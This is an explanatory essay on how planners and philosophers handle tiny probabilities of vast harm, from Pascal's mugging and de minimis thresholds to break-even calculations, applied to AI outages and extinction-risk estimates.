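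The victim could reply that larger threats are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. This is often sensible, but expected value theory doesn't require anyone's probabilities to fall that fast. The same trick could work in a budget meeting, where a consultant who can't justify an AI safety audit by citing a possible $1 billion loss could cite a $1 quadrillion loss instead, and nobody could show that it was a million times less likely.

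In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes several proposed thresholds. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet gave a similar reason for choosing 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's, so people who agree to ignore tiny probabilities may still disagree about which risks to ignore.

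Maximising expected value does not always give the best results in the long run, although people often defend it on that ground. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines that Satan offers Pascal a bet every fifty years. If Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers terrible pain until the next offer. If he wins, Satan creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. The prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value, but over 20 million bets the chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex, so the almost certain result is a billion years of torture.

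The story is a good argument for neglecting only those events that will almost certainly never happen, even over a very long run. An AI failure with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is not one of them, because it has a 3% chance of happening within thirty years.

Smith agrees that people may ignore some risks, such as the chance of killing someone on a short drive to the shops, but doubts that probability alone can identify them. Suppose someone puts one marked ticket in a barrel of blanks, draws a ticket, and kills an innocent person if it is the marked one. Smith thinks nobody may ignore that possibility, even if there are so many blanks that the drive is more likely to kill someone. The proposed difference is that a fatal crash requires something abnormal, such as brake failure, while drawing the marked ticket is as normal as drawing any other. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility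 Theory* responds to three objections to the theory and suggests ways to develop it.

Under this distinction, a hospital would have to take into account a harmful answer that a language model gives once in a trillion tries, because it resembles the marked ticket. The same hospital might be free to ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage if it would take an abnormal series of faults to cause one. Smith's theory may describe how people feel about imposing risks on others, but it would be a strange way to divide a safety budget, because the hospital could end up spending money on the far less likely failure and ignoring the other.

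### Precautions with risks of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that precautions create risks too, so a rule against taking any risk of harm would also forbid many precautions. Suppose a group of hospitals stops using AI to sort patients because each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared error would kill 1,000 people. The ban prevents 0.1 deaths a year on average. If the AI would have saved two patients a year by spotting infections early, the ban does more harm than good. The National Academies similarly say that cautious assumptions about chemicals may fail to protect people if they reduce uncertain risks but increase known ones.

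Sunstein's point is a reason to count the risks on both sides, not to ignore the small ones. A planner who treats a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero would rightly keep the AI in this example. But the planner would also keep it if the shared error could kill 100,000 people, even though it would then cause an average of ten deaths a year while saving two lives.

### Dividing a risk until nothing is left

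Whether an event falls below a probability threshold can depend on how finely a planner divides the possible events. In an ensemble of 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A planner who ignores everything below 1 in 1,000 would discard all of them, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

In an example from Smith, a homeowner who ignores risks below 1 in 15,000 wants to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. The risk of releasing asbestos dust is above the threshold, so the homeowner counts it. But half of the affected houses contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, so the chance of each type is only 1 in 20,000. If the homeowner lists the types separately, both risks fall below the threshold and are ignored, although the two types are equally harmful.

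Kosonen applies the same reasoning to time. Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 9 million for any given hour, far below Buffon's threshold. Even Monton's threshold would let us ignore the whole risk if we divided the century into intervals shorter than about 16 microseconds. Kosonen calls it "mad" to ignore a high total risk for this reason, but finds it hard to see how a simple threshold can avoid that result.

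Tail discounting avoids this problem. In the version Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a planner sorts outcomes from worst to best and uses the extremes at each end only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a planner with 10,000 scenarios would set aside about ten at each end, however finely the scenarios were described. But the worst ten may matter most. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1, the worst 0.1% of cases account for about 53% of the average loss, compared with about 3% for an exponent of 2. Kosonen adds that a person who follows this rule can be led through a series of choices and end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

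Engineers have a more practical solution, which is to limit the total risk and then divide it among the possible causes. British nuclear inspectors have aimed to keep the frequency of one class of severe radioactive release below one in a million reactor-years, with no single chain of faults contributing more than one in ten million. They still have to add up the chains, because 50 chains just inside the individual limit would total almost 1 in 200,000, well above the overall limit. Aircraft regulators started with a limit of one catastrophic accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed about 100 kinds of failure could cause one, so they allowed each a chance of one in a billion per hour.

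The total limit is stricter for the reactor than for the airliner. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the aviation limit would have such an accident about once in 3,300 years, compared with once in a million years for the reactor's severe release. Some difference makes sense, because a release could affect a whole region.

A government could use the same approach for AI. It might aim to keep the yearly chance of losing card payments for three days below 1 in 1,000, then divide that allowance among provider failures, shared data centres and errors common to many models. Nobody could then dismiss the total risk by splitting it into causes that each look negligible.

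### Small risks that add up

When many people each ignore a small risk, the combined risk can be large. Suppose a country has 500 AI systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a failure that closes a region's hospitals. Each operator might reasonably call that chance negligible, but the chance of at least one such failure is about 5% a year and 39% over a decade.

Stefánsson and Lundgren argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that the principle of ignoring sufficiently small probabilities faces a dilemma. Either it leads people to ignore things they shouldn't, or people with limited time and information can't use it. The first problem arises, for example, when a process is sure to kill exactly one of a million people. Each person's risk is only one in a million, so the principle could lead people to ignore a certain death. Aven and Seif (2022) defend the principle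 as a useful way of handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren reply in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) that it causes problems whether people apply it locally or globally.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is probably that they add up over a long run. Pruss (2022) suggests discounting small probabilities when evaluating whole policies instead of single choices. A driver would then consider the risk of a lifetime without a seat belt, which is large enough to count, instead of the risk of one trip.

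The same problem affects defences. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If 100,000 systems each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, together they have a 99% chance of stopping it. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, none will fire. Hospitals could make the same mistake if each decided that its backup was too unlikely to affect the outcome of a national emergency.

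### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Giving up thresholds altogether also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. The next is worth 100 years and has a 99.8% chance. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

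Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must be one of the following:

- **Reckless:** for any certain good, there is some larger prize that would justify giving it up for an arbitrarily tiny chance.
- **Timid:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitive:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

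A person with a reckless theory can accept every trade but is open to Pascal's mugging. The discounting rules that avoid this are timid, which can be just as hard to accept. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That looks like a clear improvement. The engineer then makes 999 more such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one. The final plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this plan is no better than the original, which means rejecting at least one of the improvements.

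Timidity can also make a decision on Earth depend on what happens in distant galaxies. If value has an upper limit, and enough good things have happened elsewhere to bring the universe close to it, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* supports a moderate theory under which people don't chase tiny chances of enormous value. Philosophers have not agreed on which drawback to accept.

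Most planners can avoid the paradox because their losses have a practical limit. A loss that starts at $1 billion can grow tenfold only four times before it reaches $10 trillion, so the devil can offer only a few trades. When losses are limited, planners also need no special rule to ignore very small probabilities, because the expected loss is tiny. For example, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected cost of half a cent. The philosophical dispute matters mainly for extinction, where some people count the lives of all future generations as part of the loss.

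### Ruin

Nassim Taleb and several colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. If the yearly chance of ruin stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance that it happens within 10,000 years is 63%, and over longer periods it becomes almost certain. They therefore want people who propose an action that could cause global ruin to show that it is safe. They don't apply this rule to local harm, even when it is severe. Their argument would apply to a permanent loss of human control over AI, but not to an AI outage that closed a country's banks for a week, because the country could recover.

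The argument against accepting a small risk of ruin is strongest when the same risk is taken forever. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1% each year, the total over all future years is only about 1%. A society can therefore take a small risk of ruin for a while without being doomed, if it keeps reducing the risk. Refusing a technology can also leave other dangers in place. For example, AI might help someone start a pandemic, but it might also help prevent one.

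An absolute rule against ruin would also require a government to spend its last dollar on reducing the chance of extinction from one in a trillion to one in two trillion rather than on repairing a hospital roof. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

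### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion using cost-benefit analysis. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer, and Weitzman combined this with uncertainty about how bad climate change could be. Because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, their distribution has a heavy tail. According to his dismal theorem, the expected loss can then be infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything for a little more safety.

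A simplified example uses a common measure of welfare, −1/C, where C is the share of today's consumption that people still have. If consumption falls to C, the loss of welfare is

loss = 1/C − 1

The table compares two invented tails. In the heavy tail, each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times rarer than the last, and in the light tail it is 100 times rarer. Each contribution is the loss multiplied by its probability.

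| Consumption falls to | Loss | Heavy tail: chance | Contribution | Light tail: chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0090 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0090 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0010 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

The total settles at about 0.01 with the light tail, but it grows without limit with the heavy tail because each further row adds another 0.01.

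William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite. For example, if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, the heavy-tail total stops growing at about 0.03.

Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't apply to every risk with a heavy tail. But a finite answer can still depend on where the modeller sets the floor on consumption, just as an average loss in money can depend on the cap. Moving the floor from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth doubles the total to about 0.06, and nobody has data on life at either level. Although the theorem is a poor reason to spend without limit, it does give modellers good reason to check how much an estimate depends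 on its most extreme cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for humanity would pay large sums to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk couldn't be removed. This preference can reverse if the welfare people get from growing wealth has no upper limit, because the gains can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety. The model estimates the value of safety, but it can't show that a particular safety programme would provide it.

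### Are the risks from AI tiny?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks much of this debate is irrelevant to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to taking this principle too far, but replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

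Price relies on the expertise of the people giving the warning rather than on the claimed probability alone, because a mugger can also claim that a threat is 10% likely. Many leading AI scientists are among those giving the warning about AI, which makes it much more credible than the mugger's, even though their numbers are unreliable. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 1% chance that the experts who put AI extinction at 3% by 2100 are right. That alone gives a risk of 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, which is still above Buffon's threshold. To get below it, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.6% sure that those experts are wrong.

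Whether a risk exceeds a threshold can also depend on whose estimate is used. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Under a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the danger would have been negligible by the managers' figure but not by the engineers'. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The table shows the same problem for AI. It compares HSE's limits for a member of the public with the median estimates of AI-caused extinction from the 2022 tournament and the related public surveys, each spread evenly over 78 years. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

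| Estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Yearly risk | HSE's category |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Public, asked for a percentage: 2% | 1 in 3,900 | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |
| Public, asked for "1 in X": 1 in 30 million | 1 in 2.3 billion | Broadly acceptable |

Three of the four estimates are far above one in a million a year, so Price has a good case that the risk isn't negligible by ordinary safety standards. But that case depends on setting aside the fourth estimate, which came from asking much the same public in a different format. HSE's limits for individuals also don't distinguish scattered deaths from the end of humanity.

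HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the site has more than a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing at least 50 people. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths, and even the lowest estimate in the table would be far too high. But nobody could demonstrate a risk that low, for AI or anything else. HSE also warns that its guideline may not be valid for very different hazards, even a burst dam.

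Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. Even at that rate, the world accepts several serious accidents a year because there are so many flights. Price doesn't say whether the limit for AI should apply to each year, each new model or the whole technology, and the choice could change the total risk enormously.

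In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, whose group ran the survey of 272 experts, similarly says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the catastrophe killed a million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 400,000, which HSE would call tolerable. But the 2% yearly chance of the catastrophe itself would be about 100 times what HSE allows for a single accident that kills 50 people. Thompson's comparison is therefore fair for a disaster with mass deaths, but less so for the survey as a whole, whose definition of catastrophe also includes purely financial losses, which neither HSE limit covers.

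### The break-even probability

A planner can often avoid choosing a threshold by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. Suppose a programme costs $200 million a year and would halve the damage from an AI failure that would otherwise cost $10 trillion. If the failure happens, the programme saves $5 trillion. The yearly probability at which its cost equals its expected benefit is

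break-even probability = yearly cost / loss prevented = $200 million / $5 trillion = 1 in 25,000

If the yearly probability is higher than that, the programme is worth its cost on average. As in the hospital's choice between extra nurses and a second provider, people only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below the figure. Someone who estimates it at 1 in 100 and someone who estimates it at 1 in 5,000 should both support the programme. If all the credible estimates are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, everyone should reject it.

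When estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point of 1 in 25,000, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, but it can show how likely the higher estimate must be to be right to justify acting. Suppose one group says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 1,000,000. The weighted average is above the break-even point if the first group has more than about a 4% chance of being right. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the first group is at least that credible than to estimate the probability of the failure themselves, though there is no record against which to check their judgement.

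The answer also depends on how well the programme works and how large the loss is. The table shows the break-even probability for the same $200 million a year.

| Share of the loss prevented | $10 trillion loss | $1 trillion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2.5 |

A programme that prevents 0.5% of the loss justifies the same spending as one that prevents half only if the disaster it addresses is 100 times as likely. Planners may know as little about a programme's effectiveness as about the disaster's probability, but effectiveness is often easier to test. A hospital can switch off its AI service for a day to see whether the backup works, but nobody can run a similar test to find out how often a $10 trillion failure happens.

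Benefits in ordinary years strengthen the case for the programme. If the backup generators and trained staff also save $50 million a year during storms and small outages, the programme's net cost falls to $150 million and the break-even probability to about 1 in 33,000. Sunstein's point weakens that case. If the programme itself creates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a separate $10 trillion disaster, perhaps because every hospital now relies on the same emergency software, its expected cost rises by $100 million. Without the savings in ordinary years, the break-even probability would then rise to about 1 in 17,000.

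A programme that passes this test can still be the wrong choice if the money would prevent more losses elsewhere. If the government could use the same $200 million to prevent $600 million in losses from routine computer failures, the AI programme would have to prevent at least as much on average, which requires a yearly probability above about 1 in 8,300. However, a government that is especially unwilling to risk a $10 trillion loss could reasonably pay more than the average benefit. HSE describes a way to favour safety by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a government were willing to spend up to three times the expected benefit, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 75,000.

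The method gives little protection against exaggerated estimates of loss. Raising the claimed loss from $10 trillion to $10 quadrillion lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 25 million. For property and income, a planner can reject the larger figure because it is more than everything people own. There is no agreed limit on the loss from extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today will reach a much higher break-even probability than someone who counts trillions of possible descendants. If the number of descendants can grow without limit, no probability is small enough to ignore.
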